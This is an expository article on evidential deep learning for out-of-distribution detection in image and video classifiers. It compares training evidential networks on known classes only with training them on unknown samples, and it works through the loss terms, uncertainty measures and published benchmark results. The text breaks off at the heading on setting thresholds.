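# Evidential deep learning for out-of-distribution detection: calibrating on known classes versus training with unknown samples

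## How an evidential classifier expresses unfamiliarity

Evidential deep learning (EDL) is a family of methods for building neural-network classifiers that output an amount of evidence for each class. The proportions between the amounts give the prediction, and their total indicates how much support it has. A low total should mark an input unlike the training data, called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. In most research on evidential classifiers, this means an input that belongs to none of the known classes, the ones the network learned to recognise. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, the paper that gave the approach its name, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) asked whether a network trained on handwritten digits could answer "I do not know" when given a picture of a cat.

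Researchers train evidential classifiers to express unfamiliarity in two ways. The known-class strategy trains and calibrates the evidence using only data from the known classes. The unknown-sample strategy also trains on inputs from outside those classes, either collected or generated, and penalizes any evidence the network produces for them. Both strategies use much the same output layer.

### What softmax leaves out

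An ordinary classifier with K classes ends in K numbers called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so a digit classifier distributes all of its probability over the ten digits even when the input is a picture of a cat. It could in principle spread the probability evenly, but ordinary training does not encourage this, and the exponential magnifies small differences between logits: logits of 6, 1 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.99, 0.007 and 0.007. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so subtracting 5 from all three leaves the probabilities unchanged.

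Sensoy and colleagues illustrated the problem by rotating an image of the digit 1 in steps and giving each rotated version to LeNet, a small image classifier. The network labelled it a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high softmax probability for the wrong digit. In their evidential version, the class probabilities dropped sharply and the reported uncertainty rose once the rotation reached about 50 degrees.

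### From logits to evidence

An evidential classifier keeps the body of the network and replaces the softmax layer. It first passes the logit for each class k through a function that cannot go below zero, which gives the evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for that class. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Later work often uses a smooth function such as softplus or the exponential.

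Adding one to each amount of evidence gives the concentration parameters, $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$, of a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over whole vectors of class probabilities. With three classes, every such vector is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty in one class and whose centre stands for (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The Dirichlet distribution assigns a density to each point:

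$$D(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

where $B(\alpha)$ is a constant that makes the total come to one. If every α is 1, all the exponents are zero and the density is flat, so no vector of probabilities is favoured over another. Raising one α pulls the density towards that class's corner, and raising all of them together gathers it in the middle.

The quantities used in practice follow from the sum of the parameters, the total concentration $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$:

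- the expected probability of class k, which serves as the prediction, is $\alpha_k / S$;
- the belief in class k is $b_k = e_k / S$;
- the vacuity, or uncertainty from lack of evidence, is $u = K / S$.

The beliefs and the vacuity add up to one, and the expected probability of a class equals its belief plus an equal share of the vacuity, $b_k + u/K$. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, the belief is 0.8 in the first class and zero in the other nine. The vacuity is then 0.2, so S is 10/0.2 = 50 and the evidence for the first class is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The expected probability of the first class is 41/50, or 0.82, and that of each of the others is 0.02.

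Evidence can be thought of as a count because, in Bayesian statistics, someone who starts from a flat Dirichlet distribution and observes class k a certain number of times adds that number to $\alpha_k$. Evidence of 40 thus corresponds to forty observations of the class, and Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, suggest that "observation" might have been the better word. But the network computes evidence for a new input with a learned function rather than by counting, so whether the output behaves like a count depends on the training.

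### Ignorance and conflict

Three outputs of a three-class network show what the extra information is good for.

| α | Evidence | S | Expected probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 1) | (9, 0, 0) | 12 | (0.83, 0.08, 0.08) | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 | 0 |
| (20, 20, 20) | (19, 19, 19) | 60 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

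When α = (10, 1, 1), the network has some evidence for one class and none for the others. When α = (1, 1, 1), it has no evidence for any class. When α = (20, 20, 20), it has plenty of evidence, divided equally among the classes, as it might for a smudged digit that resembles three different numerals. A softmax classifier that gave equal probabilities for both the smudged digit and an unfamiliar input, such as a picture of a cat, could not distinguish them. Entropy, the usual measure of how evenly probabilities are spread, could not distinguish them either, because it depends only on those probabilities. Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, using (1, 1, 1) and (50, 50, 50), and conclude that vacuity is the score to use for OOD inputs.

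Dissonance is the name for uncertainty that comes from strong evidence for several competing classes. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018), in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, define it by comparing beliefs in pairs. The balance between two classes is

$$\mathrm{Bal}(j,i) = 1 - \frac{|b_j - b_i|}{b_j + b_i}$$

which is 1 when the beliefs are equal and 0 when one of them is zero. Each class then contributes its own belief, multiplied by its average balance with the other classes, where classes with more belief weigh more in the average:

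$$\mathrm{Diss} = \sum_i b_i \, \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} b_j \, \mathrm{Bal}(j,i)}{\sum_{j \ne i} b_j}$$

For (20, 20, 20) every balance is 1, so the dissonance is the sum of the beliefs, 0.95. For (10, 1, 1) the formula divides zero by zero, because the leading class's rivals have no belief. The table gives 0 because the dissonance approaches zero as the rivals' belief does. *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* (Zhao, Ou and colleagues, 2019) gives the intermediate case of (20, 20, 50), which has a dissonance of 0.59 because one class is ahead but the other two still have substantial support. Dissonance can never exceed 1 − u, so an output with almost no evidence cannot have high dissonance.

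In the table, the clear prediction (10, 1, 1) has five times the vacuity of the evenly split prediction (20, 20, 20). Vacuity depends on the total amount of evidence, not on how it is divided among the classes, so it is a poor guide to whether a prediction is right. It also depends on the number of classes, K. *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* (McNamara, 2026) demonstrates that vacuity can therefore mislead when a test compares inputs with different numbers of classes.

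### Kinds of uncertainty

Machine-learning research more commonly divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise, mislabelled examples or overlapping classes in the data, and more training data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, which more data can reduce. Vacuity corresponds fairly directly to epistemic uncertainty. Dissonance is harder to classify. Ambiguous inputs often produce it, but Gao and colleagues regard it as a mixture of both kinds rather than purely aleatoric.

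In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) separate model uncertainty, which concerns the network's parameters, from distributional uncertainty, which arises when the test input comes from a different distribution than the training data. They argue that different causes of uncertainty call for different responses, because distributional uncertainty is a reason to collect data of the new kind, which would do little for an inherently ambiguous input. In their scheme, the Dirichlet distribution should have a sharp peak in a corner of the triangle for a confident prediction, a sharp peak in the centre for an ambiguous known input, and a flat density for an OOD input.

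The same division has a numerical form. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the expected probabilities. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the probability vectors that the Dirichlet distribution describes, for which Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, give the formula

$$-\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{S}\left[\psi(\alpha_k + 1) - \psi(S + 1)\right]$$

with ψ the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. What remains after subtraction is the mutual information between the label and the probability vector, a measure of distributional uncertainty. For both (1, 1, 1) and (20, 20, 20) the total is ln 3, about 1.10. The average entropy is 0.83 in the first case and 1.08 in the second, which leaves 0.27 and 0.02. For (10, 1, 1) the remainder is 0.07. Mutual information thus puts the three outputs in the same order as vacuity,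 though on a very different scale.

Ulmer and colleagues tested the idea on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of three species of flower. For a test point where two species overlap, the evidential network placed its density between the corners for those two species. For a point in an empty region, roughly equidistant from all three species, its density was almost flat, whereas an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks still favoured two of the species. This is a tiny problem with a few chosen points, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that these density shapes are an ideal that the usual way of training a network does not encourage.

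### Three tasks and their measures

Papers use uncertainty scores for three different purposes and do not always keep them apart.

**Misclassification detection** aims to identify the inputs from known classes that the network has labelled wrongly. An output of (20, 20, 20) should rank as risky here. Vacuity does not flag it, but the largest expected probability does, because it is only 0.33.

**Calibration** concerns the probabilities themselves: among predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

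$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,|a_m - \hat{p}_m|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin m, $a_m$ the share of them that are correct and $\hat{p}_m$ their average confidence. If a bin has an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, its gap is 0.1. A lower ECE is better, though the averaging can hide a large error in one bin, as *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) points out. Good calibration does not imply good detection of errors. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its scores cannot distinguish wrong predictions from correct ones because they are all the same.

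**OOD detection** is the task of deciding whether an input belongs to any of the known classes. When a digit classifier is shown a cat, no label is correct, so its confidence can't be calibrated against accuracy. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Perfect separation is rare. For example, Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, shows a digit classifier that is highly uncertain about some digits but barely uncertain about some pictures of clothing.

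AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better. Some papers instead report the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) is useful when OOD inputs are rare, but its baseline changes with their proportion in the test set.

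All of these figures depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the test contains. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. A meerkat is near-OOD because it is a new class but still an animal in a similar kind of picture, while a house number is far-OOD. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 are a near-OOD test and SVHN, a set of house-number images, is a far-OOD test. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, use SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD and iNaturalist and Textures as far-OOD.

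A classifier that is good at OOD detection is not reliably good at detecting its own errors or well calibrated. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same architecture on CIFAR-100 with and without CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix version was better at telling handwritten digits from the known classes but worse at ranking its own errors on those classes. They propose separate scores and thresholds for deciding whether an input is familiar and whether to trust the label. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, *VOLTA* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.80 for its own method, but considerably worse calibration for dropout. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) reports that adjusting uncertainty estimates to fit in-distribution data can make them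 worse on OOD data, so calibrating on known classes may not be enough.

Jaeger and colleagues go further and question OOD detection as a goal. They argue that if the purpose is to prevent wrong predictions, tests should score how well a method detects wrong predictions, whatever their cause. In their benchmark, which covered several causes, the plain maximum softmax probability did best overall. Their argument is strong where the only decision is whether to accept a label, but weaker where the user needs to know why a prediction is doubtful, which vacuity was supposed to show.

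### Origins

The idea that a representation of belief needs a way to express "I do not know" is much older than deep learning. Arthur Dempster introduced a version of it into statistical inference in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer expanded it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a reasoner can assign belief to a set of possible answers as well as to a single answer. Belief assigned to the set of all answers expresses ignorance.

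Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed from the 1990s on, builds on this theory. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* introduces the term "opinion" for a representation of a subjective belief. In evidential classifiers, an opinion consists of a belief for each class, an uncertainty mass (the vacuity) and a base rate $a_k$, the probability a class would have without evidence. Each opinion corresponds to exactly one Dirichlet distribution, with $\alpha_k = e_k + a_k W$, where $W$ is the weight of the prior. Sensoy and colleagues gave every class the same base rate, $1/K$, and set $W$ to $K$, so $a_k W = 1$ and the formula becomes $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. Gao and colleagues note that subjective logic does not require this choice of $W$.

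Sensoy and colleagues applied this framework to neural networks in 2018 and trained on known classes only. In the same year, Malinin and Gales derived nearly the same output from Bayesian statistics, in a model they called a Prior Network, and trained it with unknown samples. They also explained why training had to change. If a network sets $\alpha_k = \exp(z_k)$, its expected probabilities are exactly those of softmax, so an ordinary classifier already implies a Dirichlet distribution. But multiplying every α by ten leaves those probabilities unchanged, and the standard loss depends only on them. Ordinary training therefore doesn't determine S or the vacuity.

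## Training and calibrating evidence on known classes

A network trained only on known classes gets no examples of the inputs for which it should produce little evidence. From labelled known-class examples, it has to learn both how to divide evidence among the classes and how much to produce in total, but the standard loss does not determine the total. Most known-class methods start from the loss that Sensoy and colleagues proposed in 2018. They differ in which of its terms they keep, how they turn logits into evidence, how much they add to the evidence to get α, and whether they also train the vacuity directly.

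### The original loss

For a training example, let $y_k$ be 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. A probability vector p drawn from the network's Dirichlet distribution has a squared error of $\sum_k (y_k - p_k)^2$. The loss is the average of that error over the whole distribution, which works out as

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k \left(y_k - \frac{\alpha_k}{S}\right)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k (S - \alpha_k)}{S^2 (S + 1)}$$

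The first sum is the squared error of the expected probabilities. It falls when the true class gains evidence or the strongest wrong class loses some. The second sum is the variance of the class probabilities, or how widely the Dirichlet distribution spreads around its mean. If the expected probabilities stay fixed, the variance shrinks as S grows, so more evidence lowers this sum. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance is smaller than the squared error for every class, and they take this to mean that the loss gives priority to fitting the labels.

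These two parts can leave misleading evidence in place. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. A 6 can contain the same circle, but if the training data has few such sixes, weakening the link between the circle and 0 raises the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes. They wanted the total evidence to shrink to zero for an image the network cannot classify correctly, so they added a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

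The penalty uses altered parameters $\tilde\alpha_k$, which equal 1 for the true class and $\alpha_k$ for all the others, so only evidence for wrong classes counts. It is the divergence of the resulting Dirichlet distribution from the flat one:

$$\ln \frac{\Gamma(\tilde S)}{\Gamma(K)\prod_k \Gamma(\tilde\alpha_k)} + \sum_k (\tilde\alpha_k - 1)\left[\psi(\tilde\alpha_k) - \psi(\tilde S)\right]$$

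where $\tilde S$ is the sum of the altered parameters and Γ is the gamma function. A weight of min(1, t/10) multiplies the penalty, with t the number of the current epoch (one pass through the training data). The penalty thus takes ten epochs to reach full strength. At full strength from the start, it could flatten the output for images that the network gets wrong early on but would later have learned to classify.

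The table gives the cost of four outputs of a three-class network at full penalty, when the first class is the true one.

| α | Squared error | Variance | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 1) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.06 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.83 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 0.67 | 0.01 | 3.18 | 3.85 |
| (1, 10, 1) | 1.54 | 0.02 | 2.29 | 3.85 |

Without the KL penalty, (20, 20, 20) would have a loss of 0.68 and (1, 1, 1) a loss of 0.83, although both make the same prediction. The variance part therefore lowers the loss when a network adds evidence, even if that evidence doesn't improve its accuracy. With the penalty, (20, 20, 20) has the higher loss. The penalty is large compared with the other two parts, which together cannot exceed 2.

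The 1 in $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ also pushes S up. No α can fall below 1, so if a ten-class network puts all its evidence e on the right class, the expected probability of that class is (e + 1)/(e + 10). Evidence of 40 gives 0.82, and reaching 0.99 takes evidence of 890. A loss that keeps falling as the true class's probability rises therefore trains the network to produce more evidence, whether or not it has seen many similar images.

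Sensoy and colleagues also considered two other losses. For true class $y$, the first is $\ln S - \ln \alpha_y$, the cross-entropy applied to the expected probability. The second is $\psi(S) - \psi(\alpha_y)$, the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. They preferred squared error because these losses produced excessively high beliefs and trained less stably.

Sensoy and colleagues trained LeNet on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, then trained a larger version on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. On the unfamiliar images, the evidential network's predictions were closer to maximum entropy than those of dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks. Its accuracy on the known classes was similar to theirs, at 99.3% for the digits and 83% for the CIFAR-10 classes. But the entropy plots cover only unfamiliar images, so a network that was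 uncertain about everything would have looked perfect on them. Accuracy on known classes rose to 100% as the researchers lowered the vacuity limit for accepting a prediction. This is encouraging, but it concerns errors on known classes rather than unfamiliar inputs.

### What the KL penalty removes

The KL penalty became a standard part of evidential training, but Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) argued for dropping it in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*. They trained the original method on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty and measured the average evidence per test image. They also tested OOD detection on six other image datasets and reported AUPR with CIFAR-10 images as the positive class.

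| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the true class | 283 | 1,123 |
| Evidence for all wrong classes | 1.7 | 49 |
| Evidence on unfamiliar images | 29 | 471 |
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| Mean AUPR for OOD detection | 0.823 | 0.845 |

Evidence for the true class fell by three quarters, even though the penalty does not act on that class directly. Once the wrong classes have almost no evidence, the true class needs less evidence to reach the same probability.

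Detection was better without the penalty, even though the penalty widened the gap in average evidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. With it, familiar images got about ten times as much evidence as unfamiliar ones, compared with two and a half times as much without it. AUPR depends on how individual images rank, and the two groups can overlap a lot even when their averages are far apart. The penalty also did not bring unfamiliar images close to a vacuity of 1, since with ten classes, evidence of 29 gives a vacuity of 0.26.

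Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the penalty, which pushes wrong-class evidence towards zero on every training image, although Sensoy and colleagues meant it only for images that the network cannot classify. A badly written 3 looks somewhat like an 8, so a network that outputs no evidence for 8 discards real information about the image. Chen and colleagues' version, Re-EDL, minimizes only the squared error of the expected probabilities, without the variance part or the penalty.

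Chen and colleagues' own results include cases where the penalty seems to help. When they added moderately strong random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, Re-EDL classified 44.2% of them correctly, while R-EDL, an earlier version that keeps the penalty, classified 45.7% correctly. R-EDL was also better at distinguishing noisy images from clean ones, with an AUPR of 0.830 against 0.802. With only one to twenty training images per class, neither version was consistently better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits overfitting by keeping all the outputs small. These results are a reason not to treat the penalty as useless, although the two versions also add different amounts to the evidence, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

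### Choosing the evidence function

ReLU, softplus and the exponential function all produce non-negative evidence, but they behave differently during training. For a logit of 5, ReLU and softplus both give evidence of about 5, while the exponential gives 148. For a logit of −1, ReLU gives 0, softplus 0.31 and the exponential 0.37. The slope also matters, because training changes a logit in proportion to it. At −1, the slope is 0 for ReLU, 0.27 for softplus and 0.37 for the exponential.

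Pandey and Yu (2023), in *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, prove that a training example with zero evidence for every class produces no gradient, so the network learns nothing from it, even if it is labeled. Zero evidence is the right output for an unfamiliar input but a problem for a training example. The zero-evidence region is largest with ReLU, which gives zero evidence whenever all the logits are negative. The slopes of softplus and the exponential never reach zero, but they become tiny for very negative logits.

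They showed the effect on four handwritten digits. A LeNet with ReLU evidence and Sensoy's squared-error loss, without the KL penalty, learned two of them. Its evidence for the other two fell to zero within a few iterations and stayed there, so training accuracy was still 50% after 100 iterations. The softmax version of the network learned all four. The KL penalty cannot help the network learn such examples, because it only removes evidence.

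The choice matters a great deal when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the squared-error loss gave an accuracy of 31% with ReLU, 16% with softplus and 43% with the exponential. The logarithmic loss $\ln S - \ln \alpha_y$ gave 61%, 74% and 76%. Pandey and Yu attribute the weakness of squared error to its upper bound, since the loss never exceeds 2 however bad the prediction is. Sensoy and colleagues had preferred squared error after tests with at most ten classes, but that preference does not carry over to a hundred.

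Pandey and Yu's remedy, which they call RED, is another term that needs only known-class data:

$$-u \ln e_y$$

Here $e_y$ is the evidence for the true class and the vacuity $u$ acts as a fixed weight. With exponential evidence, the term pushes the true class's logit upwards with a strength equal to $u$, so the push is strongest when there is no evidence and weakens as evidence accumulates. Adding the term raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 43% to 76% with the squared-error loss, but only from 76.1% to 76.4% with the logarithmic loss.

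They also counted how many of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images had almost no evidence (a vacuity of 0.99 or more) when the KL penalty was at full weight. All of them did with ReLU, 29,483 with softplus and only 30 with RED. With the plain exponential, 48,318 did, more than with softplus, so a better evidence function alone doesn't prevent this. With no penalty, nearly all the CIFAR-100 test images had low vacuity. A larger penalty weight made vacuity a better guide to accuracy, but a very large one reduced accuracy.

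Pandey and Yu also tested how well the CIFAR-100 networks detected SVHN's images of house numbers as OOD. AUROC was 0.743 with the ReLU evidence function, 0.806 with softplus, 0.880 with the exponential and 0.883 with RED. An ordinary softmax classifier, scored by its maximum probability, reached 0.867, which was better than ReLU and softplus and only slightly worse than the exponential.

Chen and colleagues instead favor softplus. They argue that the exponential exaggerates differences between logits, as softmax does, and that softplus preserves more of the information in their size. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, replacing the exponential with softplus improved OOD detection. This conflicts less with Pandey and Yu's results than it appears to, since they found no real difference in accuracy on CIFAR-10 (95.2% for softplus and 95.1% for the exponential) and expect softplus to suffer from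 vanishing gradients as the number of classes grows. Softplus therefore seems reasonable for ten classes but risky for a hundred, at least without something like RED.

### Adjusting the prior weight

The 1 in $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ is W/K, with the prior weight W set to the number of classes, K. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *R-EDL*, show that when there are many classes, this convention can keep a class's expected probability low even if no evidence supports any other class. If a hundred-class network has evidence of 100 for one class and none for the other 99, the expected probability of that class is 101/200, or about 0.5. With W/K set to 0.1, the same evidence gives 100.1/110, or 0.91.

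The prior weight W therefore sets how much the amount of evidence affects the prediction, relative to its proportions. At W = 0, only the proportions matter, as with softmax. At large W, the probabilities depend mainly on the amount. W also changes how much evidence the network needs to achieve a low loss. In the earlier ten-class example, a probability of 0.99 required evidence of 890, but with W/K = 0.1 it requires only 89. The vacuity becomes W/S, which is still 1 when there is no evidence.

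R-EDL makes W adjustable and keeps the KL penalty, but drops the variance part of the loss. It drops this part because the variance reaches zero only with infinite evidence, when the Dirichlet distribution has collapsed to a single point and no longer expresses any uncertainty about the probabilities.

Chen and colleagues varied W/K from 0.01 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 83.1% at the lowest value, about 90% between 0.06 and 0.5, and 88.5% at the conventional value of 1. AUPR against CIFAR-100 peaked at 0.881 when W/K was 0.3, compared with 0.870 at 1. They chose 0.1 because it gave the best validation accuracy among the values they considered. This selection method needs no unfamiliar images, and it came close to the best value for OOD detection.

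R-EDL's improvement over the original method depends on which results for the original are used as the baseline. In the first R-EDL results, AUPR was 0.850 against SVHN, compared with 0.791 for the original method, and 0.877 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.842. In the later Re-EDL paper, Chen and colleagues reran the original method under consistent training settings, and it scored 0.823 against SVHN and 0.871 against CIFAR-100. This reduces R-EDL's gain from 0.059 to 0.027 on SVHN and from 0.035 to 0.006 on CIFAR-100. Averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, the original method scored 0.823, R-EDL 0.837 and Re-EDL 0.855. An ensemble of five ordinary networks scored 0.845 but needed five times the computation.

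Fisher-information EDL, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023, also changes the loss, using Fisher information, a measure of how much information the class probabilities carry about a concentration parameter. In a Dirichlet distribution, it shrinks as that parameter grows. Chen and colleagues describe the method as using this to allow a larger variance for classes with a lot of evidence, which makes predictions less extreme. In the first R-EDL comparison, Fisher-information EDL scored 0.830 on SVHN, compared with 0.791 for the original method. In the later comparison, it averaged 0.820 over the six collections, slightly below the original method's 0.823.

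The R-EDL paper also compares these methods with temperature scaling, which divides the logits of an ordinary softmax classifier by one constant, fitted on held-out data from the known classes. All four methods were trained on CIFAR-10, and the AUPR figures use the maximum expected probability as the score.

| Method | ECE on known classes | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.011 | 0.819 | 0.869 |
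| Original EDL | 0.201 | 0.789 | 0.843 |
| Fisher-information EDL | 0.400 | 0.833 | 0.854 |
| R-EDL | 0.035 | 0.850 | 0.877 |

Fisher-information EDL had by far the worst calibration and the second-best detection of house numbers. Temperature scaling had the best calibration and detected the near-OOD CIFAR-100 images better than both older evidential methods. R-EDL had the best detection on both collections and the second-best calibration.

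### Evidential Uncertainty Calibration

All of these losses affect the vacuity indirectly, through the evidence for particular classes. Bao, Yu and Kong (2021), in *Evidential Deep Learning for Open Set Action Recognition*, added a term that acts on it directly. Their starting point is that a well-calibrated classifier should be certain when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. An existing measure, accuracy versus uncertainty, is the share of predictions that satisfy this: those that are accurate and certain plus those that are inaccurate and uncertain, divided by the total. A count like this has no useful gradient, so Bao and colleagues replaced it with two smooth penalties, which they call Evidential Uncertainty Calibration (EUC):

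$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EUC}} = -\lambda_t \sum_{\text{correct}} p_i \ln(1 - u_i) \;-\; (1-\lambda_t) \sum_{\text{wrong}} (1 - p_i) \ln u_i$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the largest expected probability for training example i, and $u_i$ is its vacuity. The first sum covers the examples the network currently classifies correctly and falls as their vacuity falls. The second covers the misclassified examples and falls as their vacuity rises. Misclassified examples from known classes thus serve as substitutes for the unfamiliar inputs missing from training.

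The weight changes during training according to

$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0 \exp\left(-\frac{\ln \lambda_0}{T}\,t\right) = \lambda_0^{\,1 - t/T}$$

where T is the total number of epochs. Bao and colleagues set $\lambda_0$ to 0.01, so the weight is 0.01 at the start, 0.1 halfway through and 1 at the end. They reasoned that errors dominate early in training and correct predictions dominate later, and that the emphasis should follow. The table works through three predictions of a ten-class network.

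| Prediction | Unweighted | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, p = 0.7, u = 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, p = 0.5, u = 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0 |
| Wrong, p = 0.9, u = 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0 |

The two wrong predictions have the same low vacuity, but the factor 1 − p gives the more confident one a fifth of the other's penalty. This seems backwards, since calibration most needs to fix confident errors with plenty of evidence. When all the evidence is for one wrong class, 1 − p equals 0.9u, so the penalty is −0.9u ln u, which is largest at a vacuity of about 0.37 and falls towards zero on either side. Below 0.37, if the gradient passes through p as well as u, the network can reduce the penalty by producing even more evidence for the wrong class. This need not happen in practice, because the classification loss strongly discourages it, but the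 calibration term doesn't help on such examples.

The weighting also has a drawback. The term that raises vacuity keeps more than half of its weight for the first 85% of training, then quickly falls to zero by the end, so the final epochs only lower the vacuity of training examples that the network already gets right. A network that has fitted its training data almost perfectly also has few errors left to learn uncertainty from.

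### The action-recognition experiment

Bao and colleagues tested EUC as part of DEAR (Deep Evidential Action Recognition), a system that identifies human actions in video. They used exponential evidence and the logarithmic loss, and left out the KL penalty because its digamma function was numerically unstable on large-scale video data. DEAR also includes a component meant to stop the network from relying on scenery, since a network can learn to recognise surfing from the water and sky alone.

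The debiasing component adds two side branches during training. One receives the video features in shuffled time order, and the other processes them without combining information across time, so both rely largely on static cues. The main branch learns features that are as statistically independent of the side branches' features as possible. To test this, Bao and colleagues trained a network on ten actions in ordinary videos and tested it on the same actions in unusual settings. Debiasing raised accuracy in the unusual settings from 26.6% to 34.4% and left accuracy on ordinary videos unchanged at 91.2%.

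For the main experiment they trained on UCF-101, a collection of videos in 101 action classes. The unfamiliar videos came from HMDB-51, with 51 classes, and the much larger MiT-v2, with 305. They repeated the comparison with four backbones, the networks that extract features from the video. The softmax baseline used its maximum probability as the score, and DEAR used vacuity. The figures are AUROC values.

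| Backbone | HMDB-51, softmax | HMDB-51, DEAR | MiT-v2, softmax | MiT-v2, DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.757 | 0.771 | 0.799 | 0.815 |
| TSM | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.824 | 0.839 |
| SlowFast | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.870 |
| TPN | 0.780 | 0.792 | 0.814 | 0.818 |

DEAR was ahead in all eight comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.041, and its accuracy on the known classes stayed within one percentage point of the baseline's. Two aspects of the set-up complicate the result. A few classes in the unfamiliar collections overlap with UCF-101, and Bao and colleagues left them in to keep the test standard, so some "unknown" videos show known actions. The backbones were also pretrained on Kinetics-400, a collection of videos in 400 action classes, so the evidential training used only known classes but built on features learned from a much wider range of actions.

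The ablation gives a better idea of what calibration contributed. Bao and colleagues added the components one at a time, using the TPN backbone and HMDB-51. The evidential loss alone had an AUROC of 0.7712. Adding calibration (EUC) raised it to 0.7749, and then adding debiasing raised it to 0.7923. A plain softmax classifier with the same backbone scored 0.7797, so the evidential network beat it only with debiasing. Most of DEAR's advantage in this case came from better features. Bao and colleagues do not report a softmax classifier with the same debiasing, so the ablation does not show whether the evidential output added anything.

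Bao and colleagues also measured ECE for the full system with and without EUC. On the known classes, it was 0.029 with EUC and 0.030 without. For the decision between known and unknown, it was 0.239 with EUC and 0.256 without. As they emphasise, EUC helped more when unknown videos were involved. But even with EUC, the system's confidence was off by about 24 percentage points when it had to decide whether an action was known, compared with about 3 points on known actions.

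Changes to the basic loss gave gains of a similar size. When Chen and colleagues put R-EDL's loss into DEAR with the I3D backbone, AUROC rose from 0.771 to 0.779 on HMDB-51 and from 0.815 to 0.823 on MiT-v2. Re-EDL, which has no KL penalty, reached 0.780 and 0.824.

The remaining errors show how much the system depends on its features. Of the HMDB-51 actions, the full system most often mistook "shoot ball" for a known class, usually archery. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the large area of grass in both kinds of video. Calibrating the output can do little about such errors, because if the network relies on the grass, its features do support the archery label.

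### Setting a threshold from known data

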